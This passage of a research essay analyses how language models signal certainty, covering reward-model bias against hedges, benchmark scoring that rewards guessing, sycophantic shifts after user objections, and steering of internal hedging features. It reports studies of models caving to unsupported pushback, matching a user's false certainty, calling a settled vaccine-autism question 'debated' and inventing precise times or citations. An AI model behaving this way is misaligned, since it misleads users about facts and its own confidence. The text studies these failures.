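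The word "certain" can also change the claim that a coder has to check. Teigen and Juanchich told participants that Henry had made five errors in a test and asked them to rate how correct two statements were on a scale from 1 to 4. "Henry made four errors" averaged 1.74, while "It is certain that Henry made four errors" averaged 2.34. Some participants evidently took the second statement to mean that he made at least four.

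The speakers in these experiments were people, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested wording attributed to an AI. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain and boosted openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, and on hedged ones about 10 per cent. Because reliance was so high for both plain and boosted openings, the test couldn't show which sounds surer, but it does show that people treat an answer without a hedge as confident.

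### What preference training rewards

Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Zhou and colleagues found signs that this process discourages models from expressing uncertainty. The GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models they tested in 2023 seldom expressed it unless a prompt asked them to. When prompted, the GPT and LLaMA-2 models used more hedges than boosters before preference training, but more boosters afterwards.

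One reward model gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, boosted wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. It scored only opening words, so the results may not carry over to complete answers. In the human choices used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters therefore leaned slightly against hedges without favouring boosters. But the texts also differed in content, so raters may have rejected some hedged ones for other reasons.

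*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by keeping the answer fixed. It tested the same reward model and four newer ones with pairs such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the rate at which they scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

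Fein and his colleagues' correction shows that the bias was hiding useful information. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, h. The researchers subtracted the average list for plain answers from the average for hedged ones, scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p, and removed that direction from each answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

After the correction, the reward models gave higher scores to plain wording on questions where they had already ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and to hedged wording on the other questions.

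The important contrast in both studies is between a hedge and a bare assertion. If training discourages hedges and does little to encourage "certainly", models are left with bare assertions, which have no value on Halliday's scale.

### Why grading leads to guesses

Grading also puts pressure on models to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", a model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining, so it should always guess. Even a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds this scoring in four long-established benchmarks, and in a common training method that gives no reward unless the model's number matches the correct one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations behind influential leaderboards and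 found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

If "I don't know" earns r points, a model scores higher on average by declining whenever p is below r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added such a reward to training. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

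This argument explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not why it leaves out the hedge. A grader that checks only the city gives the same mark to "it's Canberra" and "it's probably Canberra". Preference training can explain the missing hedge, since it gives the unhedged answer a higher score.

### How often current models hedge their errors

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent), but most wrong answers had no hedge. These rates imply that 1,000 answers would include about 110 hedged errors and 334 unhedged ones.

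The study coded answers as hedged, qualified or assertive. Only 2.1 per cent of wrong answers were assertive, while 73.2 per cent were qualified, which researchers shouldn't equate with bare assertion. The codes scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Hedges can be useless for spotting wrong answers to specialist questions. *MRI-Eval* (2026) analysed 5,460 free-text answers from four models about MRI physics and scanner operation. Hedging scored about 0.50 on the same measure for every model, so the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones.

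### Confidence without modality

Wording can convey confidence in ways that none of the codes record, such as through precision. Teigen and Juanchich cite earlier evidence that people think speakers who use precise numbers are more confident than those who use round ones. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) reports asking a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, and said only when challenged that it had no access to the time. "It's mid-afternoon in Tokyo" would also have been a bare assertion, but it wouldn't have suggested that the model had access to a clock.

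*RIGOURATE* (2026) found that scientific claims overstating their evidence more often contained precise or absolute quantities, words like "completely" and "exactly", and words like "will" and "guaranteed". Halliday's categories could capture only the last group, and only where "will" expresses a judgement of probability.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. Coding modality clause by clause would miss this effect, because a one-line answer would get the same code on its own as it would at the end of three paragraphs. Training doesn't always favour length, however. When Fein and his colleagues expanded correct answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, the oldest reward model scored them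 higher, but several newer ones became more likely to score a concise wrong answer above them.

A citation may work similarly, by suggesting that somebody has checked the claim. DeVilling describes models that invent authors, journals and reference numbers and format them perfectly. A coder using Martin and White's categories would record "Smith (2019) shows" as an endorsement whether or not the article exists, and would have to look for it to find out.

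Models can also leave an assumption unstated. If a user asks "When did the bridge open?" without naming a bridge, a model that replies "In 1932" has assumed which bridge the user means. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked context in this way. Of the 471 answers that models attempted, 52.0 per cent were wrong, and only 27 first stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. The models hedged their wrong answers to these questions about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions.

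Coders can also make the opposite mistake of missing doubt expressed without modal words. For example, "The question doesn't say which bridge" weakens the answer that follows. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), models mentioned the problem with the question in 42 to 70 per cent of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions. A coder who read only the clause containing the answer would overestimate how confidently those models gave it.

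### Which overconfident answers the codes find

A search for high-value expressions finds few confident errors. Zhou and her colleagues found boosters in only 17 per cent of wrong answers, even though most of their prompts asked for signs of certainty or doubt. Coding every claim, including those with no modal word, catches plainly stated errors but also plainly stated correct answers. At the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, 828 of 1,000 answers would contain no hedge, and 494 of those would be right.

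In the answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, "The bridge opened in 1930" and "It carries trains as well as cars" have the same code. Only checking the facts shows that the second is correct and the first is a confident error, since the bridge opened in 1932.

Overconfidence in hedged claims can be detected only across many answers. A single wrong answer with "probably" may be one of the errors that the word allows for, but if only 40 per cent of a model's "probably" answers are right, the model is overconfident.

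A model's wording can also be compared with its internal confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70 per cent confidence on each of 50 questions, gets exactly 35 right and words every reply as "The answer is X". Its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but its wording is too strong for all 50 answers, including the 35 correct ones. A check against the facts would find the 15 errors but wouldn't show that the model was only 70 per cent confident in each answer. If it had been fully confident each time, its wording would have matched its internal confidence, and Yona and colleagues would call the same 15 errors honest mistakes.

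Users depend on the same distinction. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when researchers hedged exactly the turns where a model was wrong in a collaborative task, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell less, from 57 to 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56 to 62 per cent, which could also be due to chance but is what one would expect if hedges elsewhere make a plain statement sound more certain.

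## When a model gives way to a user, does it change the claim or only its commitment?

Suppose a model has answered "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. I'm sure it's Sydney." The user gives no evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy if the model moves towards the user's view anyway. The model can switch to Sydney, commit less firmly to Canberra, or do some of both. Most tests of sycophancy record only which answer the model gives.

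### Four replies to one objection

The replies in this table are invented. The first answer was a bare assertion, so any modal value below high counts as lowered commitment.

| Claim | Commitment | Reply | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | It's Canberra. | Bare assertion about Canberra |
| Kept | Lowered | It's probably Canberra. | Probability, median, implicit objective |
| Changed | Kept | It's Sydney. | Bare assertion about Sydney |
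| Changed | Lowered | It may be Sydney. | Probability, low, implicit subjective |

A user who reads "It's Sydney" loses the right answer without warning, while one who reads "It's probably Canberra" still has the right answer but less reason to rely on it.

Each reply in the table supports one city, but real concessions are often vaguer. One example is "You may well be right, though it is usually given as Canberra". The first clause gives the user's claim a low modal value. The second only reports what unnamed people say, and "usually" describes how often they say it. The model has stopped asserting Canberra without asserting Sydney. A test that extracts the final answer would probably pick out "Canberra", the only city in the reply, and record that the model did not give way.

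A coder can handle such replies by recording the model's commitment to each claim separately. Its commitment to Canberra falls from a bare assertion to a report, while its commitment to Sydney rises from none to low. This method also covers a model that insists ("It's definitely Canberra") or withdraws ("I'm not sure").

### What a final-answer score misses

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models replied freely. To record the final answer, Lee added "Final answer: (" after the reply and checked which letter the model gave the highest probability. Lee also recorded one feature of the wording, whether the reply opened with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize".

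On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, OLMo-2 7B changed 19.7 per cent of its correct answers when it had room for a long reply. Its rate of "verbal-only" agreement, in which it conceded but kept the correct letter, was 80.0 per cent. Lee doesn't say what the second figure is a percentage of, but the two add up to more than 99 in all three of OLMo's runs, which suggests that nearly every correct answer ended in either a new letter or a concession. Qwen3-8B changed 12.6 per cent of its correct answers and never conceded while keeping the letter. Counting only changed letters puts the two models seven percentage points apart and leaves out the much larger difference in their wording.

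An opening concession doesn't by itself lower the modal value of the answer. Taken literally, "You're right" is a bare assertion that contradicts the letter the model then gives, and "I apologize" may be only polite. The letter also came from text that Lee added, so someone who read only the reply might have understood a different answer. The results show that a reply's wording can conflict with the final answer, but not how much commitment to the letter the wording still expressed.

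*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports a reply that an automatic verdict and human raters judged differently. A user who wanted to claim 90 per cent of a house as a home office, as a protest, asked the model to validate the protest. The model said it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest", then refused to support the claim itself. The automatic verdict was "Challenged", but human raters gave the reply the maximum score for sycophancy. A coder would have to treat the sympathy and the refusal as separate claims, because "absolutely" strengthens only the sympathy, and the firmness of the refusal depends on its own wording.

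A brief search turned up no study that codes the modality of a model's answers before and after an objection. The closest is *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), which showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after each correct answer. The models switched between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of the time. First answers that the models later abandoned contained more hedges than those they kept. Replies in which a model switched contained about six times as many phrases like "I stand corrected" as replies in which it held. But the paper reports hedging only for the first answers, so its results can't show whether a model that kept its answer also stated it less firmly.

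Their word lists wouldn't settle the matter either. The list of hedges includes "but", "however" and "although", which in Martin and White's scheme usually counter an expectation rather than express doubt. The program also searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, so it would find "but" inside "distribution".

A before-and-after study would need a control, because asking again may itself change the wording. Suppose that, among the answers a model keeps, 30 per cent are stated less confidently after an objection and 18 per cent after "Could you answer that again?" The objection would then account for only 12 percentage points. The study would also need to include objections to wrong answers, since users should want the model to back down from those.

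### When softening is reasonable

An objection can carry information even if it gives no reasons. Suppose users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones. An objection should then halve the odds that the answer is right. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:6, a probability of 0.54, so moving from "probably" to "may" would be sensible. If the model starts at 0.99, the same objection lowers the probability only to 0.98, which hardly justifies a hedge. A test that treats all softening as sycophancy would therefore penalize some good reasoning.

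Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two cases by measuring uncertainty before applying any pressure. They gave seven models questions with four options and sampled each model's answer 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. If p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose option a, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

H is 0 bits if the model always chooses the same option, about 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10 between two, and 2 if it spreads its choices evenly over all four. The researchers then added a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked each model to choose between that option and its original answer. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

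| Questions | Always the same answer (H = 0) | Varying answers (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Individual models differed widely. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0 per cent of the time when its answers never varied and 77.2 per cent when they did. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5 per cent of the time whether or not its answers varied.

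"Pure sycophancy", the term Guo and his colleagues use for switching at H = 0, is too strong. H measures certainty among the four original options, and the suggestion was a fifth. A model that always preferred one option to the other three could still find the new one better, especially if its first choice was wrong. In the main experiment the prompt only asked the model to consider an alternative, so it could switch without deferring to anyone. A hundred identical answers also don't prove complete certainty, because an option with a 3 per cent chance on each run would fail to appear in a hundred runs about 5 per cent of the time.

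Another experiment kept the suggested option fixed and changed who supported it. Models generally switched more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to the attending physician or to a panel of senior economists. That looks like deference to authority, although an expert's opinion is also evidence, and a model should give some weight to a doctor's view of a diagnosis.

The models replied only with a letter, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss subtler conformity in style. To extend the method to wording, a researcher could let the models answer in sentences and compare how far the modal value drops at each level of entropy. Softening would be hardest to defend where a model had given the same answer every time and the user had added no new information.

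Changing the claim can be an improvement too. If a model gets a share a of its answers right at first, abandons a share k of those when challenged, and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

Lee found that Qwen3-4B first answered 66.0 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. When asked "Are you sure?" and given up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reply, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. The question seems to have worked partly as a prompt to check, provided that the model had enough tokens to do so.

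### Does a more certain user get more agreement?

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested whether models agree more with users who sound more certain. Its prompts included phrases such as "I think maybe", "I think probably" and "I'm certain", which roughly match Halliday's low, median and high values. On three datasets, six models judged whether somebody on Reddit had behaved badly, chose the better of two answers to a question, and answered contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter.

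Each prompt had two versions, one leaning towards a chosen stance and one leaning away from it. The score compares how often the model took that stance in each:

S = log₁₀ [(P(stance | towards) + τ) / (P(stance | away) + τ)],

where τ is a tiny number, 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. If a model condemns the Reddit poster in 80 per cent of cases when the user leans that way and in 40 per cent when the user leans the other way, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means that the user's leaning had no overall effect.

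Scores were mostly positive and tended to rise with the user's certainty. When users made plain statements about the Reddit disputes, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54, 0.68 and 0.70 at the three levels of certainty. At the highest level, it was five times as likely to condemn the poster when the user leaned that way. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on the contested questions. It averaged −0.35 at the highest level, so it tended to move away from users who sounded certain.

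Commands such as "Consider that…" produced the most consistent rise, but certainty may not be the only cause. In the Reddit prompts, the low-certainty command ended with the tag "will you?" and the stronger ones had no tag. The largest scores also depend heavily on τ, the tiny number that replaces zero. Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition of the answer-comparison task. With 500 prompts, a score above 2.7 is possible only if the model never chose the stance when the user leaned away from it, which leaves a zero for τ to replace. With τ = 0.001, Mistral's score would have been about 2.97.

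The models could answer with only one token, such as "Yes" or "A", so the score measures only which claim they chose, not the modality of a reply. Forcing a choice can also distort the size of a change. Suppose the user's leaning lowers the probability that a model gives to "Yes" from 0.51 to 0.49. Because the model always outputs its most probable token, this counts as a complete reversal. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as no change, though in words the model might have moved from "almost certainly" to "probably".

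In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of false statements in 19 ways and tested 18 models. They counted a model as persuaded that London is the capital of France only if it accepted London and rejected Paris in separate yes-or-no questions. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive wordings, while weak wording ("The capital of France might be London") was among the least.

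It is sometimes reasonable for a model to give more weight to users who sound certain. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a user's certainty adds no facts, so a model that responds to it is yielding to social pressure. Their argument is convincing for a moral dispute that the model can read for itself. On a factual question, people who sound sure are often more likely to be right than people who are guessing, so their certainty is weak evidence. It should count for very little when the model already knows the answer, as it would for the capital of France.

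### Why "maybe?" can win more agreement than "right?"

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the models, by an average of 27.3 percentage points.

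Part of the explanation is that the version with "maybe?" can be read as asking whether Luna might be the better choice. A model can say yes to that question about both Luna and Willow without contradicting itself, because it has agreed only that each might be better. Bhalla and Gligorić's models had to pick a side, so they couldn't accept a "maybe" for both.

Parikh reduced this ambiguity with the wording "I should go with Luna, maybe?", since either name could be good enough. The gap shrank to 20.6 points. Compared with the neutral question "Should I go with Luna?", "right?" lowered agreement by 17.0 points and "maybe?" raised it by 3.6.

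When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including many that had resisted "right?". Parikh concludes that models respond to the form of the request more than to how committed the user is. The gap between the two tags also seems to come from later training. In four openly documented training pipelines, the initial models showed no detectable gap, and the final ones had gaps of 10 to 28 points.

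On questions of taste, a model may agree with a user simply because it has the same preference. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore presented both sides of each topic in separate conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than movies. That alone would look sycophantic, but the model usually rejected the reverse claim, so it had a stable preference. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. The same check would help with wording, because a model that writes "probably" about books whichever side the user takes isn't using the hedge to concede.

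### Concessions in the wording

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, lists seven forms of inappropriate agreement, including concessions of this kind. The last column of the table below shows what each would look like to somebody coding modality.

| Form | What the model does | What a coder would find |
|---|---|---|
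| Explicit agreement | Endorses the user's claim | The user's claim, often as a bare assertion |
| Stance instability | Reverses a sound position under pressure | A changed claim |
| Implicit agreement | Signals agreement through hedges or "balanced" framing | Lower commitment to the correct claim |
| Certainty matching | Adopts the user's level of certainty against the evidence | The same claim with a higher or lower value |
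| False balance | Hedges a correct claim to avoid dismissing people outside the conversation | Lower commitment, or views attributed to others |
| Unwarranted deference | Leaves the judgement to the user | No claim |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant concern | Nothing to code |

Certainty matching is the clearest case of a model changing only its commitment, which can become stronger or weaker. If the evidence for a supplement is mixed but the user is sure it helps, a sycophantic model may change "it may help" to "it certainly helps". A measure that counts only softening would miss this change.

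A reply can weaken a claim without using modal words. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply calls the scientific picture "complex and still debated". That clause contains no modal expression, and it is false, since scientists reject the link. The reply never states the correct claim, that vaccines don't cause autism, so a coder who examined only the claims it makes would find no loss of commitment.

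The researchers used a language model to sort replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to assess whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It matched the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 replies, and in all 24 errors it flagged a reply that the majority didn't. But none of the seven types is specific to certainty matching or false balance, so the results can't show how common either is. "Soft challenge" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a firm correction worded politely or a correction that the model now makes with less confidence.

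*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user from praising them, as in "You are fantastic". Praise needn't change either the claim or the model's commitment to it. The paper also analyses only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Studies of wording could do the same, to avoid treating a model that doesn't know the answer as one that is deferring to the user.

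### Can a reply become gentler without becoming weaker?

People can hedge out of politeness, so a softer correction may express as much confidence as a blunt one. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested how existing measures of sycophancy score gentler wording. They had a model rewrite comments that told Reddit users they had behaved badly, so that each comment acknowledged the user's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored as markedly more sycophantic. People rated the rewritten comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale.

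This shows that the measures don't separate manner from judgement, but it doesn't show that commitment stayed the same. The check tested whether the comment reached the same verdict. "You were wrong" and "I think you were probably wrong" reach the same verdict with different degrees of commitment, and the gentler style includes hedging.

Changing the manner can also change the judgement. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict as told by the user and as told by an outsider, and compared how much fault they assigned to the user. The score is

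Syc = P(more fault in the outsider's version) + ½ P(equal fault),

so 0.5 means that the user gained nothing overall by telling the story. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47, but 0.56 after an instruction to be more receptive. At 0.47, cases in which telling the story helped the user were 6 percentage points rarer than cases in which it hurt. At 0.56 they were 12 points more common. When the model first wrote its judgement and then revised only the wording, the score was 0.48. A developer who wants a gentler tone can therefore largely protect the claim by settling it first.

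### When the softened sentence is advice

Advice needs different codes from factual claims. Suppose a model tells a user, "The cut is probably infected. You should see a doctor." The user doesn't want to make a fuss, and the model replies, "The cut is probably infected. You might consider seeing a doctor." The claim about the cut keeps its median value, but the modulation, Halliday's term for modality applied to actions, changes from a median obligation ("should") to a low-value suggestion ("might").

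The proposed action has changed too, from seeing a doctor to thinking about seeing one. A coder could therefore record two changes.

| Advice | Obligation | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| You should see a doctor. | Median | Seeing a doctor |
| You could see a doctor. | Low | Seeing a doctor |
| You should consider seeing a doctor. | Median | Thinking about it |
| You might consider seeing a doctor. | Low | Thinking about it |

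In Halliday's terms, advice to see a doctor is a proposal. It can be wise or unnecessary but not true or false, so a coder has no correct answer to measure overconfidence against. The coder can still check the claims that support the advice, by asking whether the cut was infected and whether "probably" was justified.

If a researcher put "probably", "should" and "might" on one scale of confidence, the second reply would look less certain about the infection, even though the model repeated that claim word for word. Softer advice may also be the right response to a user's wishes. The user's reluctance to make a fuss is relevant to what they will do, though it isn't evidence about the cut. Whether the softening is harmful depends on how dangerous it would be to wait, which a researcher can't tell from the modality of the reply.

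## Does anything in the model correspond to the commitment its words express?

When a model moves from "it's Canberra" to "it's probably Canberra", something in its computation must have changed. Researchers have found internal signals that they can strengthen or weaken to make a model hedge more or less. These adjustments often change the claim too, so they don't separate commitment from the claim as neatly as Halliday's grammar does. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone is committed to a model's answer.

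### Which box is the pencil in?

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one. The story determines how certain the answer should be, whereas with trivia a researcher has to estimate what the model knows.

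The model answered in three formats. In one it completed a sentence that began with the object's name, in another it could reply "I don't know", and in the third it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain. The model consistently sounded certain in the 150 stories that determined the answer, but it also often sounded certain in the 300 that did not.

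| Format | False certainty when the story left the matter open |
|---|---|
| Completing the sentence | 14% |
| Option to reply "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The 14 per cent figure covers only about 240 answers, because the researchers left out 61 in which the model listed the possible places or repeated the clues. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because the model had to rate its confidence before giving any answer. A rating of 5 could therefore express certainty that the story didn't settle the question.

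When a story settled the matter, Qwen3-4B wrote plain assertions with words like "is" and never used "must". The experiment therefore compares plain assertions with low-value modality, and its results don't cover "probably" or "certainly".

### Twenty features that produce "might"

To see what led the model to produce "is" or "might", Mazzaccara and his co-authors used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates part of a model's computation with many units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word, and picked the 20 that ranked highest on both counts.

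Strengthening these features to 1.5 times their normal activity turned 23 of the 34 falsely certain sentences into hedged ones, and strengthening them to 2.5 times turned 32. Switching them off made the model assert plainly in every story where it had correctly hedged. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty, or 20 features chosen at random, changed nothing.

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model asserts plainly by default, using features common to both kinds of story. Hedging overrides this default and depends on a small group of specialised features. When that group is too weakly active, the model makes a false assertion. This resembles English grammar, in which a speaker hedges a plain assertion by adding a word. The comparison is only suggestive, because removing 20 features can't rule out a larger group that specialises in certainty.

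The 32 corrected errors are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers strengthened the features only in answers they already knew to be falsely certain, and a program that put "might" into every answer would have corrected all 34. To show that the features improve the model's judgement, the researchers would also have to show that the same boost leaves "is" in place when the story makes clear where the pencil is.

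The features affect more than two English words. Strengthening them turned 30 of 82 wrong answers in the second format into "I don't know". When the researchers translated the stories and strengthened the same features in the wrong answers, accuracy on the uncertain stories rose from 43.9 to 57.2 per cent in Italian and from 64.1 to 70.6 per cent in Chinese. But strengthening them lowered only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. The model gave those ratings of 5 an average probability of 0.95, so it might have become less confident without changing its output. A model's numerical rating can therefore stay the same while its wording changes, which is a reason not to substitute one for the other.

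Sometimes the boost changed the claim. When the question was whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, "it's certainly possible" became "an unusual and impractical scenario". Something can be both possible and impractical, so the second answer makes a different claim, not just a weaker one. In another answer, "someone can start a fire" became "someone could start a fire". The original "can" describes what kindling makes possible, which Halliday would count as part of the content. The 20 features therefore affect both content and commitment, which Halliday distinguished.

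These results come from one model with about four billion parameters, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode turned off. They cite evidence that more parameters and step-by-step reasoning both reduce overconfidence. Larger models may produce hedges differently.

### A direction for doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a simpler signal in several models. They subtracted averages as Fein and colleagues did with reward models, comparing the trivia questions that drew the most hedged answers with those that drew the firmest ones. This gave a direction r, which they added to the model's internal state h in varying amounts:

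h′ = h + αr.

A positive α made the answers more doubtful and a negative α made them firmer. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. But the questions that draw hedged answers are probably more obscure, so the direction may partly represent how unfamiliar a question is.

Ji and her co-authors compared this verbal uncertainty with the model's uncertainty over meanings. They measured the latter by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that meant the same thing, and calculating how evenly the answers were spread over the groups. The average correlation was 0.28 to 0.34 in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and 0.60 in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

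Refusals account for some of the mismatch in the smaller models. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses strong doubt, but its answers all mean the same thing, so its uncertainty over meanings is zero. Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.4 per cent of the questions in one set, where the correlation was 0.59, and 42.8 per cent in another, where it was 0.05.

The researchers then steered each model towards doubt when it sounded more certain than its uncertainty over meanings justified. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions.

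| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and firmly worded | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong and hedged | Almost none | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Steering reduced firmly worded errors by 10.1 percentage points, but hedged errors rose by only 3.4, and most of the difference became refusals. Steering therefore made the model withdraw claims more often than state them less firmly. A coder using Halliday's categories would treat refusals and hedged answers as different outcomes, because "I don't know" leaves no claim about the subject to code. Pushing the model by the same amount in random directions also reduced firmly worded errors, by about 4.4 points, so less than 6 points of the reduction depend on the specific direction used.

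### Do models know when to use "may"?

A model could have an internal signal for doubt and still choose the wrong modal word. The hidden-object stories come from an earlier study, *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025), which follows the linguist Kasper Boye in dividing epistemic meaning into evidence and commitment. The stories control the evidence and test whether a model chooses the modal that expresses the matching degree of commitment, "may" or "has to".

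Eight open models from 2024 took the test. The four small ones chose correctly 51.2 to 72.3 per cent of the time, and the four with 70 or 72 billion parameters 79.6 to 95.3 per cent. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right, the one that called for "may" and the one that called for "has to". For Qwen2-7B the figure was 2.4 per cent. If b is the share of pairs with both answers right and o the share with exactly one right, then

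accuracy = b + o/2,

so o = 2 × (0.512 − 0.024) = 0.976. Since the right word differs within each pair, getting exactly one right means giving the same word both times. Qwen2-7B did this in nearly 98 per cent of pairs, and its choice of word was almost unrelated to the evidence.

Models in all four families did better when the right answer was "has to". Li and colleagues take this to mean that models grasp necessity better than possibility. Mazzaccara and colleagues suggest overconfidence instead, since a model that leans towards the stronger word will do better when that word is correct. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations.

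"May" and "must" can also express permission and obligation, so a model has to distinguish these senses from possibility and inference. Başar and colleagues found that in the three larger of their seven models, the internal representations of these two kinds of meaning differ clearly when the context is clear. Pythia 6.9B, the largest, correctly classified only 19 per cent of the conclusions with "must" when the sentences stood alone, but 93 per cent when a clear context came first. The four smaller models, trained on about five million words of Wikipedia or of speech to young children, scored between 38 and 74 per cent with the same contexts, where guessing would give 50.

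A model's representation of "must" also carries information about the preceding words. Some of Pythia's success may therefore come from recognising whether the context is about rules or clues, without separately representing what "must" means there. The results show that larger models contain the information needed to separate the senses of "must", but not that they use it when generating text.

### What would a separate mechanism prove?

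If researchers found a part of a model that controlled only hedging, they would show that the model can state the same claim more or less firmly, but not that its wording is unrelated to truth. That part could still respond to whatever distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones, just as a car's brake lights have their own circuit but come on when the driver brakes.

Ji and her co-authors have some evidence of such a link. Combining verbal uncertainty with uncertainty over meanings predicted errors better than uncertainty over meanings alone, for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The largest gain was from 0.53 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they counted refusals as non-errors, and a refusal has high verbal uncertainty by definition, so part of the gain may come from telling refusals apart from answers.

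The lack of a separate mechanism wouldn't undermine the coding either. The categories describe sentences, and a coder can sort "probably" from "possibly" without knowing how the model produced them.

A better test would look for signals of wording and of truth in the same model. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in two LLaMA models that track whether a statement is true. Moving the models' internal states along those directions made them treat false statements as true. If t is such a direction and r is the direction for doubt, then steering towards doubt changes the model's position along t by

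(h + αr) · t − h · t = α(r · t).

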